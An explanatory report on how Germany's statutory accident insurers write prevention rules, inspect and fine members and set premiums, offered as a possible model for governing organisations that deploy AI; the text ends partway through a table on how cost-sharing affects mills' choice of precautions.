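# Mutual sector insurers that write prevention rules as a model for governing AI deployers

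## What are mutual insurers, prevention rules and AI deployers?

A mutual insurer, or mutual, is an insurance company owned by the people or firms it insures, who share its losses and, in a good year, its surplus. Germany has run a compulsory version since the 1880s. Private employers there must belong to a Berufsgenossenschaft (BG), a statutory mutual that insures the employers of one sector against work accidents and occupational disease. The BG also inspects its members, charges more for dangerous kinds of work, and sets prevention rules (in German, *Unfallverhütungsvorschriften*), which are binding safety rules that a mutual writes for its members. A prevention rule might forbid running a circular saw without its guard.

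Paying claims is the only one of these jobs that most insurers do much of. The BGs both pay claims and make rules, and this combination makes them interesting as a model for governing organisations that use artificial intelligence.

### How insurance pools losses

The *Glossary of Insurance Terms* from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, describes insurance as a device that moves risk from an individual to a company and reduces uncertainty by pooling. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 workshops, each has a one-in-a-hundred chance of a €100,000 fire in a given year. A single workshop cannot plan for this, since it will probably lose nothing but could lose everything. Together the workshops can expect about ten fires costing €1 million in total, or €1,000 each. In most years there will be between four and sixteen fires, so each workshop's share will be between about €400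 and €1,600.

A premium is the price a policyholder pays for cover. A workshop might pay €1,100 a year, of which €1,000 goes towards expected fire claims and €100 towards running the insurer.

The arithmetic holds only if the fires are independent. If one cause burned down all the workshops on the same night, the bill would be €100 million and each workshop's share would equal its own loss, so pooling would achieve nothing. Losses that hit many members at once from a common cause are called correlated losses, and AI can produce them in ways that saws mostly do not.

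Much business insurance covers harm to other people. Liability is the legal duty to pay for such harm. For example, if a badly mounted shelf falls on a customer and a court finds the shop at fault, the shop owes the customer damages, and its liability insurer pays them.

### Who owns the insurer

In an investor-owned insurer, or stock company, shareholders put up the capital, keep the profits and elect the board. In a mutual, the policyholders do all three. *Global Mutual Market Share 2026* (2026), from ICMIF, the international federation of mutual and cooperative insurers, puts the combined share of mutuals and cooperatives in 2024 at 26.1% of premiums worldwide, 46.8% in Germany and 41.5% in the United States.

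Separating an insurer's owners from its customers creates a conflict of interest. Born, Gentry and colleagues (1998), in *Organizational Form and Insurance Company Performance*, give the extreme case of a stock company close to insolvency. Its managers may gamble the remaining capital on risky assets, because shareholders collect if the bet pays off and policyholders bear most of the loss if it fails. A mutual has no separate shareholders to gamble for. According to *Mutual versus stock insurers*, a paper on how the two forms raise capital, a mutual also needs less capital at the start. A stock insurer must hold capital before it can offer cover at a fair premium, but a mutual need not, because each policy it sells also brings in capital from a new part-owner.

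Mutual ownership also has drawbacks. Mutuals cannot sell shares to raise capital after a bad year. Their managers face no pressure from a falling share price if they waste money, and a policyholder with one small policy among thousands has little reason to watch the board. Born and colleagues note that managers may then run the company for their own benefit. Policyholders can also want different things, for instance when one region or line of business loses money and another makes it.

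A mutual can collect money from its members before or after losses occur. Most large American mutuals charge a premium in advance and return any surplus as a dividend. In the older "pure assessment" form, members pay nothing on joining and are billed for their share after losses occur. That form is rare in the United States because the bills are hard to collect. The BGs have used something close to it from the beginning, but their members are legally required to pay.

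The link between mutuals and accident prevention is older than the BGs. In the nineteenth century, American textile mills and other businesses set up their own mutuals because they were unhappy with what stock companies charged. Born and colleagues say these mutuals could charge less partly because they picked better risks, and partly because they inspected members' premises and recommended ways to prevent losses. Members also had some reason to restrain each other. There are anecdotes of farmers in small mutuals who did not file minor claims because they knew their neighbours would pay for them and would notice.

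### How insurance can make people careless, or careful

Moral hazard is the loss of incentive to take care when someone else bears the cost of harm. For example, a builder with full theft cover may stop locking the yard. Adverse selection is the tendency of riskier parties to buy more insurance when the price does not reflect their risk. If every driver pays the same for cover, the worst drivers have the most reason to buy it, and the price rises until careful drivers leave.

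Compulsory membership addresses adverse selection. Guinnane and Streb (2012), in *Incentives that Saved Lives*, a history of the BGs before the First World War, point out that adverse selection was impossible across the German system as a whole because firms had to join, though individual BGs sometimes tried to push a particularly dangerous firm onto another BG. Compulsion does not reduce moral hazard and may increase it, since a careless member cannot lose its cover.

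One remedy is experience rating, in which the insurer first sets a premium by the type of activity, then raises or lowers it according to the member's own record of losses. Two bakeries might start at the same premium, and the one whose staff suffer more burns pays more the next year. Workers' compensation, the nearest US equivalent of BG cover, uses this method. *Workers Compensation Experience Rating* (Ordoyne, 2020) describes a plan that compares each employer's experience with that of the average employer in the same class.

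Under prevention rules, the insurer requires the bakery to use oven gloves and sends someone to check, rather than charging it for its burns and leaving it to find a solution.

It is hard to say in general whether insurers' prevention efforts do more good than the insurance does harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) takes as its baseline how careful firms would be without insurance, when only liability, the market and self-interest press on them. Insurance then reduces care through moral hazard. Insurers can increase it through deductibles, premiums that follow risk, inspections, safety codes, research into safer methods, and refusal to pay when a policyholder broke the terms. If these efforts outweigh the moral hazard, insurance has a net regulatory effect, meaning that it reduces harm overall.

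Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has a professional interest in the answer, treats it as undisputed that this sometimes happens. It is less clear how often it happens. Critics have documented insurers that priced cover below the true risk to win customers, and others that encouraged policyholders to comply superficially or hide information. An insurer with a captive membership has no customers to win by underpricing, but it could still accept superficial compliance.

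### From lawsuits to compulsory insurance

The BGs grew out of a liability law that disappointed nearly everyone. The Imperial Liability Act of 7 June 1871 made railways pay for deaths and injuries without proof of fault, unless the victim was to blame or the cause was beyond anyone's control. But operators of mines, quarries and factories owed damages only if the injured person could prove that one of the operator's representatives or supervisors had caused the harm through fault.

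This was a deliberate choice. Frantz's 1873 commentary, *Die Haftpflicht der Eisenbahn-, Bergbau- und Fabrik-Unternehmer*, reproduces the government's reasons. The drafters argued that care could usually prevent serious railway accidents, but that mining accidents often came from natural forces or a fellow miner's mistake, and that every miner went to work knowing this. They were less comfortable about factories. They granted that a factory worker had to trust the employer's equipment and often had no say in it, but they still kept the ordinary burden of proof.

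In practice few injured workers could carry that burden. Guinnane and Streb quote an 1877 report in which the provincial government in Düsseldorf called the law "illusory in most cases" because the injured had neither the knowledge nor the money for a long lawsuit, and many accepted a small settlement or got nothing. Employers bought liability insurance, which slowed compensation further. Insurers usually paid only after losing in court, according to Fuchs's legal history of the change, *Ein sozialrechtlicher Quantensprung* (2017). Employers, meanwhile, complained that judges sided with workers too readily and awarded too much. Louis Baare, who ran a large steel company in Bochum, described the lawsuits as a gamble that turned winners into pensioners and losers into beggars.

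Baare's proposal for an insurance fund reached Chancellor Otto von Bismarck, who told officials in August 1880 to stop amending the liability law and draft an insurance law instead. The insurance was to pay smaller sums in more cases. Bismarck wanted a single imperial insurer with a state subsidy but could not get it. The compromise was a set of compulsory mutuals, each for employers in related trades.

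The Accident Insurance Act of 6 July 1884 changed the position of both sides:

- Workers received compensation whoever was at fault, even if they had been careless themselves. Someone left permanently unable to work got a pension of two thirds of previous earnings. For the first thirteen weeks the cost fell on health insurance, to which workers themselves contributed.
- Workers lost the right to sue. The exception was an employer whom a criminal court had found to have caused the accident on purpose.
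- Every firm in a covered industry became a member of its BG by law. Employers alone paid the contributions, and employers alone ran the BG.

Fuchs notes an exception to the employers' protection, which let a BG reclaim its costs from an employer who had caused an accident intentionally or by neglecting the care that the trade specially required. The worker was still paid in these cases.

The exchange seems to have suited employers financially. Guinnane and Streb cite about 182 marks per accident at one BG in 1886, against more than 500 at a private insurer in 1882. The comparison is rough because the two may have handled different mixes of injuries.

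The insurers worked to prevent accidents as well as compensate for them. According to the *Brief History* by DGUV, today's umbrella association of Germany's statutory accident insurers, prevention was an important function "from the outset". The 1884 law let each BG write prevention rules, appoint inspectors and fine firms that disobeyed. Workers had a small part in this. Commissions with equal numbers of workers and BG board members worked out the details of the rules, according to *Unfallversicherungsgesetz vom 6. Juli 1884*, a summary on a German trade-union history site. The Imperial Insurance Office (Reichsversicherungsamt), a state body, supervised the BGs and was the highest court for disputes.

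The system covered almost three million workers in 1885 and 9.2 million by 1914, when there were 68 industrial BGs. Some were national, like the one for makers of musical instruments, while iron and steel had eight regional ones. The main structure survives in German law, and BGs still write and enforce prevention rules.

### Deployers and developers

A developer builds an AI model or system and supplies it to others. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. If a hospital buys a model that marks possible tumours on chest X-rays, the supplier is the developer and the hospital is the deployer.

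The supplier chose the model's training images, tested the model, wrote its instructions and decides when to change it. If the model misses tumours in women because most of the training images came from men, the supplier was in the best position to prevent that. The hospital decides which patients the model is used on, whether a radiologist reads every image or only those the model marks, and how much time the radiologist gets. If the hospital uses a model meant for adults on small children, the hospital is responsible for preventing the resulting errors.

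Many failures fall between the two. Suppose the hospital replaces its X-ray machine and the model becomes less accurate because the new images look slightly different. The supplier may know that the model is sensitive to such changes, but only the hospital knows that the machine has been replaced.

Mutual insurers also deploy AI themselves. ICMIF reports that Wawanesa, a Canadian mutual, has put AI tools such as Copilot into everyday use, with mandatory training, rules on responsible use and a central list of proposed uses. Länsförsäkringar in Sweden runs a customer chatbot with layers of checks meant to catch invented or inappropriate answers. These are showcase examples from a trade body and include no error rates, so they are poor evidence that the controls work. They do illustrate what a deployer can do without changing the underlying model.

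A factory owner in 1884 was in a similar position. The owner usually bought machines that others had designed, but decided who ran them, how fast and with what guards, and the BG's rules applied to those decisions. The BGs therefore resemble a scheme for AI deployers more than one for developers. Existing proposals often focus on developers instead. Trout, for example, favours a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, for a few large AI developers.

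A deployer mutual would insure the AI deployers of one sector, say hospitals, and write prevention rules for them. The question is whether a body that pays for its members' AI failures could also write and enforce the rules that prevent them. A hospital mutual could require a second reading of every X-ray that an AI model marks as clear, and could charge more to hospitals that skip it. But it could not retrain the model, and if the supplier sent out a faulty update, every member using that model could start missing tumours in the same week.

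## How do Germany's accident insurers write and enforce safety rules?

The BGs now work under Book VII of the Social Code (*Sozialgesetzbuch*, SGB VII), which the German parliament passed in 1996. Section 14 requires them to use all suitable means to prevent work accidents, occupational diseases and work-related health hazards, and section 15 lets them write prevention rules. Public-sector accident insurers, which cover public employees, schoolchildren and volunteer firefighters, have the same powers. DGUV represents both groups.

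To see how the process works, suppose that solar panel installers keep falling through the plastic skylights in warehouse roofs. Inspectors at BG BAU, the BG for construction, want a rule requiring every skylight to be covered before anyone steps onto the roof.

### The test of need

BG BAU cannot simply write this down and send it to its members. In its procedure for drafting rules, DGUV (2020) lists four conditions that follow from section 15:

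- The rule is suitable and necessary for prevention.
- State safety law does not already cover the matter.
- It would not make sense to cover the matter in state law instead.
- Technical rules from one of the government's expert committees would not achieve the same aim. The statute treats this as an exception that the insurer has to justify.

The skylight rule might well fail. A federal ordinance on workplaces already requires protection against falls, and a government committee has written technical rules on how to provide it. BG BAU would have to explain why solar fitters still fall, and why the committee could not solve the problem by amending its technical rules.

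### From proposal to binding rule

Expert committees that DGUV runs for all the insurers draft the rules. In 2020 there were 15 committees, divided into more than 90 subcommittees. Some subcommittees are very narrow, such as the ones for bakeries, for sugar production, and for fairground and circus businesses. Inspectors and other prevention specialists from the insurers do most of the work in the subcommittees. The main committees also include unions, employers, the labour ministry, the federal states, and manufacturers and operators of equipment. They try to reach consensus, and if they can't, they vote, with one vote per member.

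The skylight rule would go through these steps:

1. **Project description.** The subcommittee and DGUV explain the problem, the existing law, the alternatives, who would have to comply and how long the work would take.
2. **Preliminary review.** DGUV checks the legal side, and the prevention committee of its board decides whether to go on. The labour ministry and the states then examine the proposal. Drafting can start only if the ministry agrees that there is a need.
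3. **Draft.** The subcommittee and DGUV write the text, with reasons for each provision. Committee members and all the insurers can comment, and DGUV counts silence after the deadline as agreement.
4. **DGUV's decision.** The main committee adopts the draft and DGUV's board votes on it.
5. **Preliminary approval.** The ministry consults the states and checks whether Germany has to notify the EU. If it approves, DGUV sends the text to the insurers as a model rule and suggests a common starting date.
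6. **Vote.** The assembly of each BG, in which employers and insured people have equal numbers of seats, votes on the rule.
7. **Final approval and publication.** The ministry approves the rule that the assembly passed, and the BG announces it to its members.

DGUV cannot skip the assemblies, because it is a private association and the finished rule is the BG's own law. At the last step, the ministry must approve the rule under section 15(4) if it is within the BG's powers and the assembly passed it properly. The ministry must also consult the states, but they have no veto. If a single state supervises the insurer, that state approves the rule instead, after consulting the ministry.

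Sources differ on the order of the middle steps in the list. *Beauftragte nach der DGUV Vorschrift 1* (2026), by the Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste), places the preliminary approval before the drafting, while DGUV places it after. In both accounts, the ministry judges whether a rule is needed before anyone drafts it. The ministry must give weight to the insurers' own first assessment when making that judgment.

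The ministry also supervises prevention more closely than most of what social insurers do. The state can usually check only whether an insurer obeys the law, but in prevention it can also check whether a measure is sensible. So although the BGs write their own rules, a government department reviews the content twice.

These steps take time, and DGUV's procedure sets no overall deadline. The committees must review each rule at least every five years, and a revision goes through the same steps as a new rule. This pace may be tolerable for rules about skylights, but AI models can change several times a year. A deployer mutual that copied the procedure would risk approving rules for systems its members had already replaced.

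### Binding rules, recommendations and guidance

The insurers avoid some of the delay by putting the detail into non-binding documents. *DGUV Vorschrift 1*, the general prevention rule for every sector, illustrates how the layers fit together.

The prevention rules, which DGUV calls *Vorschriften*, rank below state law. Vorschrift 1 binds employers and insured people, and DGUV's text extends it to foreign firms that work in Germany but belong to no German insurer. It sets out the employer's basic duties in fairly general terms. Section 13, for instance, lets an employer delegate safety duties in writing to someone reliable and competent.

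A third layer, the *Regeln*, explains how to comply. The one that accompanies Vorschrift 1 explains that an employer who delegates a job must still check that it is done. DGUV describes the *Regeln* as expert recommendations that collect what the insurers have learned from prevention work. They can also address hazards that no binding rule covers. Below them are leaflets and other guidance on particular machines or tasks.

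If an employer follows the technical rules of a government committee, the authorities generally presume that it has met the ordinance behind them. Insurers' recommendations, such as a *Regel*, create no such presumption, as the food and hospitality insurer BGN points out in its edition of *DGUV Regel 100-001*. But a *Regel* is much easier for DGUV to adopt. The ministry receives the project description for information but does not have to approve the text, and no assembly votes on it. The prevention committee of DGUV's board makes the final decision.

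The number of binding rules has fallen because many of them duplicated state law. In 2011 the federal government, the states and the insurers agreed on guidelines that give state law priority and oblige the insurers to repeal prevention rules that conflict with it. Repeals had already begun by then. North Rhine-Westphalia's official gazette, GV. NRW. (2005), printed the public-sector predecessor of Vorschrift 1 with an annex of older rules to be repealed. Hesse's public accident insurer, UKH (2014), told its members that state provisions would replace some rules and that the insurers would harmonise the rest.

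The BGs kept more power than their shrinking list of rules suggests, because Vorschrift 1 makes the state's safety laws part of the employer's duties. BG inspectors can therefore enforce those laws too. Vorschrift 1 also covers people whom state law may leave out, since state law mainly protects employees. Forum Verlag, a publisher of safety manuals, gives schoolchildren, students and volunteers as examples.

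### Inspectors and their orders

Suppose the skylight rule is in force and an inspector arrives at a warehouse where fitters are working beside uncovered skylights. Section 19 of SGB VII lets inspectors enter business premises during working hours, examine equipment and documents, demand information, take samples and investigate the causes of an accident. They can enter at any time of day or night to prevent urgent danger. They do not always have to announce visits in advance. An article in DGUV Forum (2023), an issue of DGUV's magazine devoted to inspection, argues that unannounced visits are indispensable in construction.

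Inspectors usually start with advice. If the employer does not act on it, they can issue an order, and in imminent danger they can make the order take effect at once. According to *Zwangs- und Bußgeld* (Behrendsen, Braband and colleagues, 2023), only inspectors who have passed an examination may issue orders, and each order must state exactly what the employer or insured worker has to do. A vague order is unlawful, so the insurer could not enforce it. "Make the roof safe" would probably be too vague, and "Cover all six skylights on the north roof before work continues" would be better.

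The BG can enforce the order financially in two ways. The first is a coercive payment (*Zwangsgeld*) of up to €25,000. The BG threatens it, sometimes in the order itself, and imposes it if the employer does nothing. It can keep threatening and imposing larger sums until the employer complies. It must then stop collecting, but it does not refund what the employer has already paid.

The second is a fine (*Bußgeld*), which punishes a breach that has already happened. The maximum is €10,000 for an intentional breach and €5,000 for a negligent one. The BG itself imposes the fine under section 210 of SGB VII. An employer has two weeks to object, and if the BG upholds the fine, the case goes through the public prosecutor to a criminal court.

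The difference matters on building sites. An inspector may order fitters to cover the skylights on the north roof, then return to find that they have finished there and moved to the south roof, where the skylights are also uncovered. The fitters have not disobeyed the order, because it covered only the north roof. But if the prevention rule itself carries a fine, the BG can punish the breach the inspector saw on the first visit without having issued an order, even if someone has since covered those skylights. This is one practical reason to have binding rules as well as inspectors with good judgement.

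Fines can be small. In a case DGUV (2009) reported to its members, a court fined a self-employed builder €500 for negligently breaking the prevention rule on construction work. He appealed, arguing that he had no employees to protect, but lost.

### Recovering the cost of an accident

Even the maximum fine is not much of a threat to a larger firm. Recourse, where the insurer recovers its spending on an accident from the employer, can cost far more. Section 110 of SGB VII, the modern form of the 1884 exception to employers' protection, now allows recourse when an employer caused the accident intentionally or through gross negligence, meaning a serious failure to take obvious care.

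Suppose a fitter is paralysed in a fall through a skylight, and treatment and a pension cost BG BAU €1 million. If the inspector had ordered the employer to cover that skylight and the employer sent the crew up anyway, BG BAU would have a strong case for gross negligence. It could claim from the employer as much as the fitter could have won in an ordinary civil suit, possibly a hundred times the maximum fine.

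Recourse is a limited deterrent. It comes only after someone has been hurt, and the BG has to prove more than ordinary carelessness. A small firm may be too poor to pay, and Section 110 allows the BG to waive all or part of its claim, particularly in view of the debtor's finances. Employers can also buy liability insurance that covers recourse claims arising from gross negligence, which brings back some of the moral hazard.

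### One insurer with several jobs

A BG therefore advises its members, inspects them, fines them and pays for their accidents. In January 2026 two professional associations, VDSI and DIE ARBEITSMEDIZIN (2026), objected to a bill from North Rhine-Westphalia partly because it would have the same institution advise, supervise and insure. They thought this would create a conflict of interest and blur responsibilities. The associations are not neutral, because their members are safety specialists and occupational physicians, who do much of this advising themselves.

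An employer may still hesitate to ask for advice about a dangerous machine if the adviser can order it to be switched off. But an inspector who only punishes will hear about fewer problems. Insurers will also learn about problems late if all they do is pay claims. DGUV presents it as a strength of the system that the same insurers handle prevention, rehabilitation and compensation.

Both the BGs and the federal states inspect workplaces, an arrangement Germans call the dual system. State inspectors enforce the Occupational Safety Act and its ordinances, along with rules on matters outside the BGs' remit, such as working time. They cover all sectors in their region, while a BG inspector covers one sector. The two inspectorates' responsibilities overlap considerably, and a factory can receive visits from both.

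Section 20 of SGB VII requires the insurers and the state inspectorates to cooperate under a joint strategy. They agree on methods and priorities, run joint campaigns and exchange information about their visits and main findings. A law of December 2020 also required each state to inspect at least 5% of its workplaces every year from 2026. A member that has captured its BG would therefore still face state inspection, at least on matters that state law covers.

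### How BG BAU chooses which firms to advise

Neither inspectorate can visit every firm. BG BAU has about 500 advisers for roughly 580,000 member firms, and it uses AI to choose about 20,000 firms a year for advice, or 40 per adviser. If it chose firms at random, each would be chosen on average about once every 29 years.

Coverage is somewhat better than this sounds, because many members are self-employed people without staff. In *Sicherheitsbeauftragte* (2026), a statement to the Bundestag, BG BAU counts about 254,000 firms with employees out of a slightly higher total of 604,000. If all 20,000 advisory contacts went to firms with employees, each would get one about every 13 years. Construction is also dangerous enough that it matters which firms BG BAU contacts. The sector's accident rate per full-time worker is more than twice the average for commercial industry. In 2024 BG BAU recorded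 91,813 reportable accidents, 78 of them fatal.

Dangerous firms are hard to identify from their accident records. There was roughly one reportable accident for every three firms with employees, and larger firms will have had more than their share, so a typical small firm has none in most years. A roofer with five staff and no accidents may be careful or just lucky. In its comments on a draft law, *Entwurf einer Formulierungshilfe für einen Änderungsantrag der Fraktionen CDU/CSU und SPD* (2026), DGUV called very small firms' accident numbers statistically uninformative and largely a matter of chance.

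A sector insurer, unlike a single firm, can train a model on data from thousands of similar firms, which can make the model more accurate. The model could still be wrong, for example if some firms report fewer of their accidents. It may then rate those firms as safe, and BG BAU may send its advisers elsewhere. BG BAU could check for this by also visiting some firms at random and comparing what its advisers find.

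### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

On 15 October 2025 the labour ministry published a three-stage plan to make workplace safety law more efficient and less bureaucratic. Two of its proposals concerned people employers appoint to help with safety.

One proposal was to drop several kinds of appointed persons from Vorschrift 1, including some who supervise dangerous work or coordinate outside contractors. The ministry wanted this to happen "within self-administration", that is, through the insurers themselves. A member of parliament asked whether the state could simply abolish such a rule, and the Bundestag's research service gave a complicated answer:

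- The ministry's plan changes nothing by itself. The insurers would have to amend Vorschrift 1 through the usual procedure.
- The ministry might be able to withdraw its approval of the rule, but no court seems to have decided this. In 1992 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that a state authority could not withdraw its approval of a municipal by-law once the by-law was complete. The same reasoning might protect a prevention rule, though the constitution protects towns more strongly than insurers.
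- Parliament could narrow the insurers' powers by ordinary legislation, because the constitution does not guarantee their self-administration. The insurers would then have to bring their rules into line.

The BGs' rule-making power is thus fairly safe from a minister and not at all safe from a parliamentary majority.

The second proposal, which led to a public argument, was to 
raise the threshold at which firms must have safety officers (*Sicherheitsbeauftragte*). Section 22 of SGB VII required them in firms with more than 20 employees, and the ministry wanted to raise this to 50. Safety officers are employees who, alongside their normal job, check that guards and protective equipment are in place and point out hazards. They cannot give orders and do not take over the employer's responsibility. The draft that reached parliament in February 2026 differed from the ministry's proposal, and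 the final law differed from both.

| Employees | Until May 2026 | Ministry's plan, October 2025 | Draft, February 2026 | Since 29 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 | Only if the insurer orders it | None | One if there is a special danger | Only if the insurer orders it |
| 21 to 49 | At least one | None | One if there is a special danger | One if there is a special danger |
| 50 or more | Required | Required | Required; one is enough below 250 if there is no special danger | Required; one is enough below 250 if there is no special danger |

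The Deutscher Bundestag's *Materialzusammenstellung* (2026) contains the main positions, set out in written statements for a hearing on 2 March 2026. The employers' federation BDA wanted the original threshold of 50 without exceptions. It argued that training and paid time off were expensive, and that people in small firms could raise problems with each other informally. It objected especially to the term "special danger". One of its examples was a property management company with 19 staff, almost all in offices, and one technician who does repairs, where nobody could say with confidence whether a safety officer was needed. BDA also noted that in a two-person firm doing dangerous work, one employee would have to become the safety officer for the other.

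The trade union federation DGB opposed the cut altogether. It cited the ministry's estimate that the cut would remove about 123,000 safety officers, and argued that small firms were the least likely to have other safety specialists. DGB agreed with BDA that "special danger" was unclear, but drew the opposite conclusion, that the old threshold should stay. Its best argument was about the risk assessment, in which an employer lists the hazards of each job and decides what to do about them. The new law relies on this assessment to show whether a small firm has a special danger, but a firm that has never looked for its hazards is unlikely to report one. According to a survey that DGB cited, the share of workplaces with a complete assessment had fallen to 10%.

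DGUV took a position between the two. It accepted a risk-based rule but asked for usable criteria and an exemption from the new duty for firms with 20 or fewer employees. It argued that the owner of a very small firm is usually there and can see what is going on. BG BAU agreed and was more worried than most, since about 240,000 of its members have fewer than 20 employees and many of them do dangerous work. It cited an estimate that the February draft, although part of a law meant to reduce bureaucracy, would require about 290,000 additional safety officers in firms of up to 20 people across all sectors.

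None of these figures is very reliable, because employers do not have to tell their insurer when they appoint a safety officer. BG BAU conceded that nobody can give a reliable total. DGB, DGUV and BG BAU all said safety officers make work safer, but none compared accident rates in similar firms with and without them.

Parliament largely followed the insurers. It attached the change to an unrelated law on gas appliances and protective equipment, which appeared in the Bundesgesetzblatt as the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/2748 zu Notfallverfahren aufgrund eines Binnenmarkt-Notfalls* (2026). The law uses the phrase "more than 20 and fewer than 50", which DGUV and BG BAU had proposed. It also kept the insurers' power to order the appointment of a safety officer where there is a special danger, which the draft would have removed and BG BAU had defended. Finally, it made failure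 to appoint a required safety officer punishable by a fine in the same bracket as breaking a prevention rule.

The law does not define a special danger. BG BAU had asked the insurers to define it in Vorschrift 1, perhaps using the three groups of firms in another prevention rule, DGUV Vorschrift 2. A definition there would have to go through the committees, the ministry and the assemblies, like any other prevention rule. Until that happens, each employer with 21 to 49 staff has to decide what counts as a special danger.

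## How do they set each member's premium?

A BG, which is not allowed to make a profit, works out its premiums after the year ends. It adds up what it spent, subtracts its other income and divides the rest among its members.

Each member's share depends on its contribution units, which are its wage bill multiplied by a figure for its risk class. The classes and figures come from the risk tariff, the table that sorts members' activities by how much their accidents cost. The formula has hardly changed since the 1880s:

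premium = total costs × (the member's units ÷ all members' units)

In an example from Guinnane and Streb, the members of a BG have 1,000 units between them, and one firm has 100. If the BG's costs for the year are 50,000 marks, the firm pays a tenth of them, or 5,000 marks, whether its own accidents cost the BG nothing or 20,000 marks.

Members found this hard to accept. In 1893 the board of an engineering BG in the Rhineland and Westphalia was still explaining to firms without accidents why they had to pay as much as similar firms that had them. It said an accident could happen in any firm.

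### From accident costs to a class figure

The early BGs counted accidents and weighted them by roughly what they cost. A temporary injury counted as 1, a death as 10, a permanent partial disability as 15 and a permanent total disability as 30. Deaths counted for less than permanent disabilities because a widow's pension was cheaper than a disabled worker's. In 1896 the Imperial Insurance Office made the BGs replace this measure with their actual spending divided by wages.

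The food and hospitality insurer BGN still does this. In the notes to its current tariff, which took effect in January 2025, BGN (2024) gives the calculation as

class figure = compensation costs × 1,000 ÷ wages

using data from 2019 to 2023. If a trade paid €40 billion in wages over those five years and compensation came to €191.2 million, its figure would be 4.78. BGN then puts trades with similar figures into one class. It has 12 classes for 32 kinds of work, and the class with the figure 4.78 contains bakeries, meat processors, flour mills and ice rinks.

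The class figures determine only how members split the bill. To calculate the premiums, BGN sets one rate for all members. According to BGN's *Geschäftszahlen 2025*, its annual figures, the rate for 2025 was 0.333, so a member paid €0.333 per €100 of wages, multiplied by its class figure. The table shows the resulting premiums for a wage bill of €300,000, about what a bakery with ten full-time workers pays.

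| Kind of work | Class figure | Premium for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | 0.50 | €500 |
| Restaurants and hotels | 2.94 | €2,937 |
| Bakeries, meat processing | 4.78 | €4,775 |
| Circuses | 9.46 | €9,451 |
| Fairground businesses | 22.95 | €22,927 |

A class figure measures cost, which can differ considerably from how often people get hurt. Meat processors had 47.7 work accidents per 1,000 full-time workers in 2025 and bakeries had 28.2, yet they share a class. Occupational disease is probably part of the reason, since BGN granted 73 new disease pensions in bakeries that year and six in meat processing. Fairground workers have accidents only slightly more often than bakers, but their accidents are worse, and in 2024 they were about ten times as likely to receive a new accident pension.

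The figure is also an average over very different jobs and firms. A hotel's cook and its receptionist count the same, and a shop that only heats up dough bought from elsewhere pays as a bakery. German courts have accepted quite large mismatches. In a case that DGUV summarises, a pastry business whose own figure was 4.0 had to pay as part of a class with 6.0. In 2002 a Bavarian court held that matching the figure to a single firm's risk was both unnecessary and legally undesirable, according to *Festsetzung eines Gefahrtarifs* (2003), a report in HVBG-INFO, the bulletin of DGUV's predecessor.

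Setting the tariff also involves judgment. A committee drawn from the BG's board and assembly drafts it, the assembly votes on it, and a federal office has to approve it. BG ETEM, which insures the energy, textile, electrical and media industries, tells its members that it need not adopt every figure it calculates and treats sharp changes with care. In its newest tariff, BG ETEM (2026) raises the figure for printers in two steps, to 4.75 in 2027 and 5.50 from 2028.

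### Surcharges, discounts and bonuses

The 1884 law allowed a BG to charge a firm more or less than its class figure implied, but few BGs did so. The board of one iron and steel BG explained in 1914 that if it could grant discounts, many firms would apply and the results would only cause dissatisfaction.

Section 162 of SGB VII requires the BGs to impose surcharges or grant discounts based on members' notifiable accidents, as the Federal Social Court confirmed in a ruling published by Omnilex (2020), a legal database. A BG may use surcharges, discounts or both, according to a court decision reported by DGUV (2008). It may also base them on the number and severity of accidents rather than their cost, according to a ruling in the database of the legal publisher Haufe.

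Some accidents do not count toward a firm's premium. One BG's clause, which DGUV quotes, excludes accidents on the way to work, occupational diseases, and accidents caused by force majeure or entirely by outsiders. The aim is to charge a firm for what it could have prevented.

In another case that DGUV reports, a BG spent about €37,800 in 2012 on treatment, sick pay and the start of a pension after an accident. It then added a 10% surcharge, or €22,690, to the employer's premium. A regional court annulled the surcharge, but the Federal Social Court found the BG's rules lawful.

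BGN uses both surcharges and discounts. It compares the cost of a firm's own accidents with the average for the firm's group. BGN's sample premium notice shows the employer both numbers and the resulting percentage. BGN also limits how far a firm can drop down the scale after an accident, explaining in *Wie funktioniert das Beitragsausgleichsverfahren?* that a single accident may be an outlier in a firm with a long good record.

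For 2025, the discounts came to €49.6 million and the surcharges to €9.4 million, about 6% and 1% of the €819 million members owed before these adjustments. BGN books the discounts as an expense, so members who get none pay slightly more. For most members, their trade and the wages they pay affect the premium much more than their own accidents do.

Section 162 also allows bonuses for preventive measures, so a firm can earn one without waiting years for its accident record to improve. In BGN's *Prämienverfahren 2026 für das Gastgewerbe* (2025), the scheme for restaurants and hotels, a firm collects points for measures beyond the legal minimum, up to 164 in the main part of the questionnaire. For example, it gets four points if it has trained more first-aiders than Vorschrift 1 requires. It must carry out a large part of the list to get any money. However, a firm may choose the measures that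 earn points most cheaply, and these may not prevent the most accidents.

### Why sharing costs weakens the incentive to prevent accidents

The firm in the earlier example has a tenth of its BG's units. If one of its workers loses a hand and the BG spends 1,000 marks on him, the firm's premium rises by 100 marks and the other members pay the remaining 900. Preventing the accident would save the firm only 100 marks.

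Guinnane and Streb put this into a simple model. Let *e* be the accident costs a firm prevents in a year, and *v*(*e*) what it spends to prevent them. The firm takes the cheapest precautions first, so each additional mark of accident costs is more expensive to prevent than the last.

A firm that pays for its own accidents gains *e* − *v*(*e*). It does best by taking care until *v*′(*e*) = 1, when one more mark spent on prevention would save exactly one mark.

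Suppose *n* equal firms split their accident costs equally. A firm that spends *v*(*e*) on prevention to save *e* in accident costs keeps only *e*/*n* of the saving. Its gain is *e*/*n* − *v*(*e*), so it stops adding prevention where *v*′(*e*) = 1/*n*. At that point, spending one more mark on prevention would save the group *n* marks, but the firm that spent it would get back only one.

Suppose ten equal mills form a class, and each could take four precautions. Each precaution would prevent 1,000 marks of accident costs a year, but their prices differ. The table shows which precautions a mill would buy if it considered only its own finances.

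| Precaution | Cost per year | Mill pays for its own accidents | Ten mills share costs | Three mills share costs | Ten mills share, with a 60% surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mill's own saving from each* | | *1,000 marks* | *100 marks* | *333 marks* | *640 marks* |
| Belt covers | 50 marks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Railings | 200 marks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Slower drive | 600 marks | Yes | No | No | Yes |
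| New machine | 1,500 marks | No | No | No | No |

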